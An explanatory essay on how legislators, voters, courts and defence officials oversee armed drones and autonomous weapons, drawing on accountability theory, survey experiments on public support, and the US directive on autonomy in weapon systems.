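# Public, state and international oversight of remotely controlled and autonomous weapons

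## What is being overseen, and what makes oversight effective

Armed drones let a crew attack from thousands of kilometres away, and autonomous weapons leave part of the choice of target to software. Oversight of such weapons is scrutiny by someone other than the people who use them, with some power to bring about change. Overseers include voters, legislators, courts, auditors, journalists, suppliers, international bodies and the officials who examine a weapon before the armed forces adopt it. Their knowledge and their power to act on it vary considerably, and largely determine whether they can keep the weapons within ethical limits.

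Supervised or fully autonomous weapons have operated in more than thirty countries, in some cases for decades, according to *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019), a study for the Dutch defence ministry. The study also estimates that only about 14 per cent of some 500 known military robots and autonomous systems had an offensive, lethal purpose. The rest were for surveillance, transport, maintenance, medical support or defence. However, outsiders do not know everything there is to oversee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed any or is developing them.

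### The weapons and the human "loop"

A distant operator decides each attack by a remotely controlled weapon. Pilots of the American MQ-9 Reaper drone, for example, mostly work from Nevada (Olsthoorn and Royakkers, *Risks and Robots*). The aircraft can fly itself to a given destination, but a human takes over before it fires. A Reaper is therefore autonomous in navigation and remotely controlled in attack, and an overseer is mainly concerned with the attack.

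A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) gives the example of the AMRAAM, a "fire and forget" air-to-air missile. The pilot decides to launch, usually based on long-range radar data and without seeing the other aircraft, and the missile then finds its target using its own navigation and radar.

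Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention. According to Horowitz, the Israeli Harpy is arguably one such weapon. This missile loiters over an area, searches for a certain type of radar and destroys what it finds. The person who launches it chooses the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar it hits.

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not itself release a weapon; people decide what to do next. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, sifts imagery and other sensor data and marks possible targets, which staff can accept or reject. Discussions of weapons can easily overlook such software. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, applies only to weapon systems, yet a drone crew that decides every attack may be choosing from a list that software produced.

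Military writers often classify the same weapons by the human's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected, as with the Reaper and the AMRAAM. With a human on the loop, the machine selects targets and fires while a person watches and can stop it. The close-in guns that protect many warships against missiles work this way in automatic mode. An operator turns that mode on when there are too many incoming threats to handle by hand, and keeps an override switch. With a human out of the loop, nobody steps in after activation.

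The boundary between "on" and "out of" the loop is blurred. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), places the US Navy's Phalanx, a close-in gun, out of the loop because a person's ability to monitor and react is far weaker than the machine's. Horowitz counts guns of this type as human-supervised. Both classifications are defensible, since a human can override the gun but a few seconds may not be enough time to do so well. Writers also disagree about the word "semi-autonomous". *Warfare* uses it for on-the-loop systems, while the Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* treats semi-autonomous weapons as a subclass of autonomous ones. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, borrowing an American definition, count a supervised weapon as autonomous because the machine picks the target and the human can only call off the attack. This definition is more useful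 for oversight, because anyone investigating a wrongful death will want to know who or what chose the target, which can't be determined from the fact that nobody used the override.

### The limits

The oldest ethical limits are also law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out three rules for attacks. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require the attacker to verify the target, choose the means and timing that will harm civilians least, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its law of war manual contains versions of all three rules.

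These rules judge an attacker by what he knew and expected, which makes oversight difficult. Olsthoorn and Royakkers recount that an American attempt to kill Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda on 13 January 2006 killed eighteen villagers in Pakistan. The number of dead does not settle whether the attack broke the rules. An overseer would need to know whom the attackers believed to be in the village and on what evidence, how many other people they expected to find there, and whether attacking at another hour or with a smaller weapon would have sufficed. Inspecting the ruins would not reveal any of this, and the people who know it are the ones whose conduct is in question.

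With an autonomous weapon, a person must make the same judgement earlier, before launch. Horowitz points out that a Harpy missile will destroy its target whether the radar stands on a military base or on the roof of a school. The radar may be a lawful target in both places, so the attack may satisfy the rule of distinction, but the missile does not weigh the harm to the children against the military gain. Only the person who launches it can do that, and they must know enough about the area to rule out a radar on a school.

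Many critics of autonomous weapons hold that a human should decide whether to kill, even where a machine could follow the rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, derive three roles that humans must keep from the legal and ethical arguments. A human must be the "fail-safe actor", who prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, the "accountability attractor", who can answer for the result, and the "moral agency enactor", so that no machine takes the decision over a person's life. Governments accept the general idea but differ over how much it requires. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service stresses that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual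 control of it.

The last limit is restraint in resorting to force at all. Olsthoorn and Royakkers discuss the argument that a war without risk to one's own soldiers is easier for a government to start, and they think that without drones the American campaign in northern Pakistan would have been much smaller, if it had happened at all. That is hard to test, and Horowitz adds that people voiced the same fear about artillery and manned bombers. Drones can also make it easier to take care, since they can fly low and slow and their crews can wait. The worry still matters for the design of oversight, because an investigator who examines a single strike, however thoroughly, will not discover that a government resorts to force too readily. To find that out, an investigator would have to examine the whole campaign and the decision to begin it.

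### Control by operators and oversight by others

Operator control is the power of the people using a weapon to direct, stop or refuse an attack, and it depends on what they know. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* puts first the operator's and the commander's understanding of what the weapon does, together with information about the situation on the ground and whatever else is in the target area. Oversight begins when someone else asks how the weapon's users exercised that power, or whether they should have the weapon at all.

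Human control of a weapon and oversight of its use can each exist without the other. A Reaper crew may have full control of its missiles while repeatedly carrying out a policy that no outsider has examined. A defence ministry may carefully examine a weapon like the Harpy and forbid its use near towns, although no operator will choose its individual targets. Having a human in the loop does not establish that a weapon is overseen, because that human is one of the people an overseer has to examine. How much an operator's approval is worth as evidence is a separate question.

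*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, is a good guide to the outsiders' side of the relationship. It is about the European Union, but its terms apply generally. An actor, such as an official or an agency, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, a criminal penalty or a veto, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman or auditor, for example, usually cannot enforce anything and relies on a parliament to put pressure on the minister.

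Much of what is called accountability falls outside this definition. Transparency does not qualify, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it. A ministry can post yearly totals of its drone strikes on a website without having to account for them to anyone. Orders, directives and budgets do not qualify either, because they are other ways of controlling conduct, and Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several. Accountability also concerns conduct that has already taken place. Oversight of weapons is somewhat wider, since it includes examining a weapon before anyone has fired it. The difference is smaller than it looks, because officials who expect a hostile judgement later tend to adjust their plans in advance.

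Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which policies pass through so many people that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. The problem is acute with these weapons. Olsthoorn and Royakkers observe that in a drone strike, one person may select the target, another fire, and a third have written the procedures that both followed; with an autonomous weapon, programmers are also involved. Similarly, when an older system, an American Patriot missile battery, shot down allied aircraft in 2003, nobody was personally held to account for the malfunction, according to Horowitz.

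Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation as a whole liable, which avoids having to identify individuals. It can call the person at the top to answer for everyone, as parliaments do with ministers. It can hold any member responsible for the whole, which offends most people's sense of justice. Or it can work out each person's own contribution, which he regards as morally far more adequate. For weapons, this last approach also needs the most information, much of which is in classified records and software.

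### Informed, influential and willing

Two conditions for effective oversight follow from Bovens's account. First, an overseer must be informed, because a forum that receives no information or cannot ask questions has nothing to judge. It must receive the relevant facts in time and be able to understand them. Second, an overseer must be influential, meaning that its judgement can stop, change or penalise what it oversees. Otherwise it can only comment. Bovens uses similar tests to assess accountability, asking whether a forum has enough power of inquiry to reveal abuse and whether its sanctions are strong enough to prevent it.

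Both conditions concern what an overseer is able to do. Bovens defines accountability in terms of possibility (the forum "can" pose questions, the actor "may" face consequences), and says explicitly that the possibility of sanctions, not their use, separates it from non-committal reporting. That seems right as a definition, but it is an incomplete description of what restrains anyone. A legislative committee can hold every document and control the budget and still leave the matter alone, because its majority belongs to the governing party, because the dead were foreigners, or because the subject wins no votes. An effective overseer must therefore also be willing to use its information and power, and have a motive for doing so. Scholars of accountability recognized this rather late. *Predicting Public Sector Accountability* (Schillemans and Busuioc, 2014) notes that research had been guided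 by the idea of "agency drift", in which an agent departs from its instructions, and adds "forum drift", in which the body that should call the agent to account fails to do so.

| Missing condition | What the overseer still has | What fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Power and motive | It acts too late or on the wrong point, or accepts the military's version for want of another | A committee learns the rules for strikes after the campaign has ended |
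| Influential | Facts and motive | Its findings are correct and the conduct goes on | An outside investigator documents deaths but cannot compel a reply |
| Willing | Facts and power | Reports lie unread and powers unused | A parliamentary majority declines to question its own government |

Oversight is ineffective if the facts, the motive or the power to act is missing altogether. But one institution need not have all three. A human rights group may have the facts and the motive, and a parliament the power. If the group can present its findings to the parliament, the two together may do what neither could alone. Their oversight then depends on that connection, which a government that wishes to avoid scrutiny can break at its weakest point.

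The kind of weapon affects the first condition most. After a Reaper strike, an investigator wants the video, the radio traffic, the intelligence behind the choice of target and the crew's account. These may be secret, but a layman could understand them. After an attack by an autonomous weapon, the investigator also needs to know why the software classed an object as a target, and a committee might not be able to work that out even with the complete code. Decision-support software can add this difficulty to a strike that otherwise looks like an ordinary human decision.

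Bovens distinguishes three standards for judging whether accountability is effective. By the democratic standard, it works if elected bodies can monitor the executive and get it to change its behaviour. By the constitutional standard, it works if it curbs abuse of power, whoever does the curbing. By the learning standard, it works if officials get better at their job. An arrangement can do well by one standard and badly by another. For example, a confidential military inquiry into a botched strike might improve the next crew's training but leave voters uninformed. Bovens also warns that too much emphasis on integrity and control can lead to an excessive focus on procedure, which makes organisations less reflective and less effective. Commanders might make the same complaint about reviews that delay a weapon their soldiers need, and it deserves an answer in each case.

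### Police patrols and fire alarms

An overseer can look for problems or wait for someone to report them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls these methods "police patrols" and "fire alarms" in its account of how the US Congress oversees the agencies that carry out its laws. According to Magazinnik's MIT lecture course, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, legislators on a police patrol inspect an agency on their own initiative. They read its documents, commission studies, send people to observe its work and hold hearings. This is thorough but expensive. In a fire-alarm system, legislators enable citizens and interest groups to monitor the agency by giving them rights of access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court and help organising around a common grievance. Legislators then act when somebody complains.

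McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms for good reason. Members of Congress want re-election. Alarms direct them to matters their constituents care about, where they can claim credit for putting things right, and leave most of the work of monitoring to others. So a Congress that seldom patrols has not necessarily neglected its duty. Magazinnik says they reached the optimistic conclusion that the bureaucracy is highly accountable.

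Congress carries out a great deal of oversight that no complaint prompted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it mostly waits for alarms. The political scientist Rachel Potter, whose *Bending the Rules* Magazinnik discusses alongside the older article, also objects that this idea treats agencies as passive. She argues that agencies respond to the procedures legislators impose and, because they move first, can shape those procedures to suit themselves.

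This argument is harder to apply to armed drones and autonomous weapons because it depends on people who notice the harm, can report it and matter to the legislator who hears them. The first people to notice a drone strike are those underneath it. They usually live in another country, have no vote in the one that sent the drone, and may not know which state or which weapon killed their relatives. Secrecy weakens the right to information on which an alarm relies, and a foreign claimant may never get a court hearing. A faulty autonomous weapon may cause no alarm until it has killed someone, and even then the survivors are unlikely to be able to say that the software was to blame. Others can raise the alarm for them, including reporters, human rights investigators, soldiers who leak and engineers at the firms that write the code. But some of them run serious risks in doing so, and they see only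 part of what happens.

So the case for patrols is stronger here than for something like a farm subsidy, where farmers can be relied on to complain. Patrols can also examine a weapon before it hurts anyone. But they take time and expertise, and they bring a legislator little credit at home. Each legislator may also prefer to leave the work to a colleague. When alarms are weak and patrols bring little reward, the third condition, willingness, is likely to be the hardest to meet.

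Any mechanism of oversight can be assessed by asking four questions: what does the overseer learn, when does it learn it, what can it do, and why would it act? Timing is a separate question because the same power can achieve more or less depending on when it is used. Officials who see test results before a purchase can refuse the weapon or demand changes to its software. A legislature that hears of a new policy within weeks can still withhold money from it. During an attack, normally no outsider is present, so any check must come from the operators and their commanders. Five years later, a court may award compensation or clarify the law for future cases, provided that someone has kept the records and the judges are willing to hear the case.

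## Whether public opinion restrains remote and autonomous warfare

Voters are the largest group of possible overseers, and in a democracy they can remove a government whose wars they dislike. Critics of armed drones fear that voters will stop objecting to wars that don't endanger their own soldiers. Defenders reply that protecting soldiers is a duty, and that air power had reduced the risk to them long before drones. Survey researchers have since tested how much drones and autonomous weapons affect public support for military action.

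### The argument from lowered costs

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that if the people who decide on a war must also fight in it, pay for it, repair the devastation and carry the debt, they will be "very cautious in commencing such a poor game". Critics of drones build on Kant's argument. They say that remotely controlled weapons prevent the deaths of a country's own soldiers, which seem to be what voters mind most about war. Leaders then have less to fear from voters, the critics argue, so they start wars more readily and continue them for longer.

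*Killer drones* (Sauer and Schörnig, 2012) argues that Kant expected democracies only to be cautious about war, although many scholars have taken him to mean that they would be peaceful. A cautious public that weighs expected losses against benefits may still choose war if the losses are small enough. Democracies are especially averse to losing soldiers, because losses erode support for the government and because liberal values give great weight to each life. Their publics accept heavy losses when national survival is at stake, but are much less willing to do so in "wars of choice" such as humanitarian interventions. Leaders have therefore tried to fight such wars with private contractors, or with air power and local ground troops, and increasingly with drones.

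In this account, drones look like a "silver bullet" for a democratic government because they seem cheaper than manned aircraft, risk no crew, and seem precise enough to satisfy the laws of war. Of the 34 countries that held medium or heavy drones in 2011, 24 were democracies. The two writers, who acknowledge that wealth explains part of that, expect drones to backfire. A single Predator or Reaper can need as many as 170 people to fly it, maintain it and handle its imagery, so the savings are doubtful, and rivals can copy the technology cheaply. Above all, they expect leaders to back missions that they would have refused if soldiers' lives had been at risk. The values that were supposed to keep democracies out of wars would then be drawing them to a weapon that makes war easier.

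According to Walsh and Schulzke's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), John Kaag and Sarah Kreps make a similar case using the economic concept of "moral hazard", in which someone insured against a loss takes less care to avoid it. They argue that drones insure citizens, politicians and soldiers against the risks of targeted killing. A president can look strong on defence without "body bags coming home", and a rival who declines to use drones may lose votes. They also make the stronger claim that leaders may no longer need popular permission at all. P. W. Singer, a writer on military robotics, observes that Americans had already lost the draft, war bonds and formal declarations of war, each of which once obliged a government to win public support.

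Public restraint on remote and autonomous warfare could fail in two ways. Voters might approve of more wars because the wars seem to require little sacrifice, or they might stop paying attention, so that their approval no longer matters. Surveys can measure a change in approval fairly easily, but they are much worse at measuring inattention because they collect an opinion from everyone asked, including people who would otherwise never have thought about the matter.

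Some researchers doubt that casualties drive public opinion. Christopher Gelpi and colleagues found that the public's expectation of success matters more than the number of dead. Charles Hyde calls casualty aversion a myth, but finds strong evidence that American policymakers and senior officers believe in it. That belief alone may restrain them, because a leader who expects a backlash will hold back before one occurs. A weapon that removes the expected backlash could therefore change leaders' behaviour even if Hyde is right about the public.

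### The duty to spare soldiers, and the precedent of air power

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that armed forces have a duty not to expose their personnel to avoidable risk, so they should not send a pilot or a platoon to do what a drone can do. He and others add that a drone's crew never has to shoot in self-defence, so commanders can forbid it to fire whenever civilians might be nearby. Bertram (2012), in *Philosophy, drone strikes, and conditional arguments*, points out that this argument is conditional. If an attack is justified, the attacker should use the method that least endangers its own side. Whether governments with drones will order more unjustified attacks is a separate question.

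Strawser's reply therefore does not refute the prediction about leaders, but it limits what critics can recommend. Few people would defend keeping soldiers in danger so that their deaths would hold voters' attention. If soldiers' deaths once restrained governments and drones now prevent those deaths, the reasonable response is to look for another restraint.

Zach Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu accept that drones lower the threshold for war and welcome it. States often decline to stop massacres abroad because voters will not accept losses in a war that brings their country no benefit, and drones would remove this obstacle. This is a fair point about some wars, but it depends on governments using their new freedom mainly to stop massacres, and nothing about the technology makes that more likely.

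The historical objection, touched on in the last section, is that aircraft made war easier to wage long before drones did. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, give examples, including Britain's use of aircraft against rebels in northern Iraq and Waziristan in the 1920s and the American cruise missiles fired at al-Qaeda bases in Sudan and Afghanistan in 1998. But they think drones differ in an important way. With earlier weapons, militaries had to choose between safety and accuracy, since a crew that flew high to avoid ground fire was less likely to hit the right building. A drone offers both, and so reduces deaths among soldiers and civilians, both of which are politically damaging. The United States has also used drones in hundreds of strikes over many years, whereas the missile attacks of 1998 were soon over.

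The history of air power shows that the problem is older than drones. Robert Morris, a veteran of an American drone unit, writes in Robohub's *Military robots* (2013) that arguing about how a war is fought obscures the real question for a democracy, which is whether it should be fighting the war at all. Most critics would agree, but they worry that fewer people will ask that question when nobody they know is being sent to fight.

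### How much drones raise support for force

In early 2015 Walsh and Schulzke ran an experiment to measure how the type of force used affects public approval of an attack. They recruited over 3,000 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and gave each a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The twelve versions of the story combined three types of force (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) with four purposes (fighting terrorists, punishing a state for threatening oil shipments, stopping mass killings or protecting a government from its internal enemies). The researchers assigned each version at random to about 300 people, so differences between the groups' answers should come from the stories.

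Participants expected the fewest military casualties from drones and the most from ground troops, as the critics would predict. They also supported drone strikes more than ground attacks for all four purposes, and more than strikes by piloted aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings. But the differences were small. On a four-point scale, average support stayed between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove" whatever the type of attack. Replacing ground troops with drones changed support by about as much as the gap between men and women, and by no more than the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip a public that is almost evenly divided, but that an unpopular war would remain unpopular.

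This is good evidence against the idea that drones make the public eager for war. The drone stories told readers that no American would be at risk, while the stories about ground troops did not mention danger, so the experiment was well suited to detect any effect of the weapon's main political advantage. It is weaker evidence about Kaag and Kreps's other claim. Everyone in the experiment read about a proposed war and then gave an opinion on it. A government that conducts a few strikes a month in a remote region may never present the public with such a proposal, and a small rise in approval would not show how few people were following events.

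In *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025) surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany about retaliation for a fictional terrorist attack on their own country. Respondents in all three countries preferred drone strikes to traditional military operations. Telling them that drones reduce the danger to soldiers made no significant difference, which doesn't fit easily with the argument that the public accepts force more readily when fewer soldiers are at risk. People may already assume that drones keep soldiers safe. They may also prefer drones for other reasons, such as a reputation for precision.

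Ethical and moral framing did lower support in the same three countries. Two earlier American studies, by Kreps (2014) and by Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace (2016), found similar effects. Alparone and colleagues report that support in these studies fell when respondents learned that drone strikes may violate international humanitarian law, which includes the rules of distinction and proportionality, while information about the strikes' military effectiveness had no effect. This suggests that people care about more than whether the strikes work and whether their own side is safe, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain drone warfare by informing the public.

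A more recent American study supports this. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin showed respondents hypothetical strikes that varied in expected civilian deaths, chance of success and type of weapon, to separate the effect of each. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, respondents favoured strikes that would kill fewer civilians even when these were less likely to succeed. They also judged some weapons more harshly than others when casualties and effectiveness were the same.

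### How firm the opposition to autonomous weapons is

Most polls have found the public opposed to autonomous weapons, and campaigners for a ban use this opposition as both a political and a legal argument. The legal argument relies on the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that refers to the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty rule applies. Campaigners say that if the public finds killing by machine abhorrent, such weapons may already violate the clause.

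An early survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter in 2013 found that about 55 per cent opposed fully autonomous weapons. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops most of all. In December 2018 an Ipsos poll in 26 countries found 61 per cent opposed and 22 per cent in favour (Human Rights Watch, 2019). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated, had commissioned the poll.

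Horowitz suspected that such answers depended on what people imagined, so he asked a version of Carpenter's question that included details about the circumstances. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude research, gives figures for a 2015 American experiment that is apparently his. Support was 61 per cent when the weapons were described as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives, and 41 per cent when they were described as offensive weapons with no such advantage. Support also rose when other countries or armed groups were said to be developing them.

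Carpenter (2016) objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* that answers to questions primed in this way do not measure conscience. Horowitz (2016) replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that opposition depends on context and that support grows when the weapons seem necessary. Carpenter has a point, since people may well abandon a real moral conviction when a questioner gives them reasons to. But governments will give the same reasons when they want to field a weapon, so Horowitz's experiment is the better guide to how much resistance they would meet.

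Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka examined the reasons for the opposition in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria, in which a commander had to choose between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one, and to say which they would prefer. With no information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, only 7 per cent of respondents chose the autonomous drone.

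Other groups received information about that risk. If both drones were equally likely to make the mistake, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled (an odds ratio of 2.0). If the remotely controlled drone was modestly more error-prone, the odds rose a further tenfold (10.2). A larger difference in risk added little (1.2, which was not statistically significant). Odds are the share who choose something divided by the share who do not, so these ratios would raise support for the autonomous drone from the original 7 per cent to roughly 13 per cent when the risks were equal, about 60 per cent when it had a modest advantage, and slightly more when it had a larger one.

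One reason people prefer a human pilot to an autonomous drone is that they assume machines make more mistakes. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents put the risk of misidentification at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the human-piloted one. But most people still preferred a human pilot when the risks were equal, so error cannot be the whole explanation. Lack of accountability appears to matter less. Telling respondents that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not make the autonomous drone more popular. In another survey of 1,037 people, however, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by such a drone. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition.

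Respondents in the main experiment had to choose between two drones and could not say that the commander should call off the strike. The results therefore show which weapon people would rather see used, not whether they approve of killing by machine. The researchers also supplied the error rates. In a real debate, those figures would probably come from a defence ministry or a manufacturer, which would have an interest in making them look good. Anyone who controls the evidence about accuracy can therefore mislead even voters who respond to it sensibly.

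Error rates also affect opinion outside the United States. For *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues repeated the exercise in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk moved opinion in similar ways in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

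Some opposition may be firmer than these experiments suggest. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) sorts people's reasons by whether they involve a moral conviction and whether they concern the weapon itself or its results. In two American surveys, moral conviction was common, but opponents had mixed reasons, and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. People who object because machines kill the wrong people could change their minds if the machines improved, but such improvements would not persuade people who think a machine should never decide to kill.

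### Polls of 2025 and 2026

The largest recent survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), suggests that the public has real but limited objections to military uses of AI. In January 2026, 9,000 people in nine countries rated six such uses from 1 to 7, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Using AI to identify targets for air strikes, with people deciding whether to strike, was more acceptable everywhere.

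The belief that AI is good for society was the strongest predictor of support for all six uses together, followed by hawkishness. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to overall support. It did predict opposition to the autonomous system, although a favourable view of AI was still about four times as strong a predictor there. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that public constraint is likely to be "selective rather than general". This leaves a large gap in oversight, because a decision-support system can shape thousands of attacks while a human approves each one, yet it would attract little of the hostility that people feel towards "killer robots".

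American poll results vary with the question. A Gallup poll in 2025 found 48 per cent against developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent in favour, but Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that opinion changed when respondents supposed that another country was working on them. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,976 adults for a technology think tank, found that 79 per cent wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Only 21 per cent supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while another 49 per cent would research them without deploying them. Asked whether the country should research and develop them even if it chose not to deploy them, 71 per cent agreed.

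A government could cite the 71 per cent to justify a development programme, and a campaigner could cite the 79 per cent to oppose the resulting weapon. The two figures are compatible, but they are of little help to a legislator deciding what to do once a rival has fielded such a weapon. The Gallup results suggest that opposition would weaken in that situation.

### From opinion to policy

Public opinion restrains leaders only if they expect to suffer for ignoring it. There is some evidence that they take notice. Erik Lin-Greenberg (2021), for instance, found that public resistance makes military officers wary of recommending force. But Walsh and Schulzke point out that elected officials decide on war, that voters also judge these officials on many other matters, such as tax, and that a small shift in opinion is unlikely to deter a leader who is determined to fight.

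An issue can affect an election only if voters know about it. In February 2026 the US defence department was in a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic over the limits the company wanted to place on military use of its systems. The dispute was front-page news and concerned weapons about which people held strong views, yet 56 per cent of Morning Consult's respondents had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about it, and only 12 per cent had heard a lot. A quarter did not know whom to trust with decisions about AI. Most people seem to have an opinion on whether a machine should decide to kill, but do not follow events closely enough to notice when their government moves towards allowing it.

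The clearest American examples of public opinion changing government policy involve soldiers' deaths. Walsh and Schulzke mention Vietnam after the Tet Offensive and Somalia after the Battle of Mogadishu, where public opposition after American soldiers were killed may have hastened withdrawal. These cases support Kant's premise. They also show how drones could weaken this restraint on governments, since a drone campaign produces no such losses.

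There is less evidence about drones themselves. General Stanley McChrystal issued directives that curbed drone strikes in Afghanistan for a time to reduce civilian casualties. Sauer and Schörnig connect this change with a criticism then current among military thinkers, that strikes which anger the local population strengthen the extremists. The opinion that mattered therefore seems to have been that of the people living under the drones, because the commander needed their cooperation. The restraint also depended on the commander's own judgment, and McChrystal's successor, David Petraeus, judged the matter differently and largely revoked the directives.

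In 2011, the Obama administration argued that it did not need Congress to authorise the air campaign in Libya, partly because the operation was limited and involved no American ground forces. The public could object, but the administration went ahead without first getting the consent of its representatives. Kaag and Kreps had this kind of development in mind.

There is even less evidence that public opinion influences policy on autonomous weapons. Jungherr and colleagues say that they do not observe how policymakers turn attitudes into policy, and none of the experiments described above links a government's decision to build or forgo such a weapon to public opinion. Opinion may have helped to put the subject on the diplomatic agenda, where campaigners cite it constantly. A 61 per cent majority in a poll does not show that governments are under much pressure.

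### Victims without a vote

Even if voters knew everything about a campaign of strikes and their government did whatever they wanted, they might still approve of attacks that are wrong. Most of the people killed are foreigners who cannot vote in the country carrying out the strikes, so its government can lose foreigners' goodwill without losing seats.

In Kant's argument, citizens oppose war because they fear for their own lives and property, so they protect foreigners only as a side effect of keeping their country out of war. Once a weapon removes most of the danger to citizens, foreigners have to depend on voters' sympathy or sense of justice. Sauer and Schörnig cite research finding that democracies value their own soldiers' lives above those of enemy civilians, and show restraint towards those civilians only while they are confident of winning with few losses of their own.

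Drones ease part of that conflict because they carry no crew, so voters can demand care for civilians without asking soldiers to risk their lives. Allison and colleagues found a preference for less deadly strikes, which suggests that many voters would do so. Walsh and Schulzke report that some scholars have concluded that Americans hardly consider civilian casualties, while more recent work finds that many people give them considerable weight.

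Even if voters give considerable weight to foreign civilians' lives, that may not be enough to prevent unlawful attacks. Suppose a strike would kill one minor militant and ten foreign villagers. Voters who learn the true numbers may support it more reluctantly, but if approval falls from 70 to 58 per cent, the strike still has a majority. Under the rule of proportionality, the villagers' nationality is irrelevant, so a voter who counts a foreign life as half a life will accept attacks that the rule forbids.

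The purpose of a strike makes this worse. In Walsh and Schulzke's experiment, respondents were most willing to use force of any kind against terrorists, which is what the United States has mainly used armed drones for. Because militants live among civilians and wear no uniform, the public is most tolerant of force where mistakes about who is a civilian are especially likely. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has also warned that remote weapons reduce their targets "to data points" (cited in Lushenko, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, 2025). If the public comes to see targets that way, it will have even less sympathy for them.

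Foreign victims can reach voters only through reporters, human rights groups and others who raise the alarm for them. The experiments on legality suggest that this work is worthwhile, because some voters withdraw their support when they learn that strikes may be unlawful. But the government does not need the consent of anyone who represents the dead. A majority of voters can decide whether their country goes to war, but they cannot waive the rights of the people its weapons kill, and their approval is not evidence that the attackers respected those rights.

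## Checks inside the defence ministry before a weapon is fielded

Officials in the defence ministry can read a weapon's test results, question its designers and refuse it before it has hurt anyone. Most other overseers lack this information and power, and voters usually learn about a weapon after their armed forces have used it. But the officials work for the same minister as the people who want the weapon, so they may be unwilling to refuse it.

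The United States publishes its rules for this process but not the resulting decisions. The rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive mentioned earlier. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last revised it publicly in January 2023. To see how the process works, suppose the US Army wants a radar-hunting missile like the Israeli Harpy.

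### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It excludes mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion exempts decision-support software that is separate from a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

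The missile is clearly a weapon, and the directive's definitions make it an autonomous one, though its maker might argue that it is only semi-autonomous because a soldier chooses the type of radar. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must select individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank does not count as a group, and neither would a type of radar. Three senior officials must therefore approve the missile unless an exemption applies.

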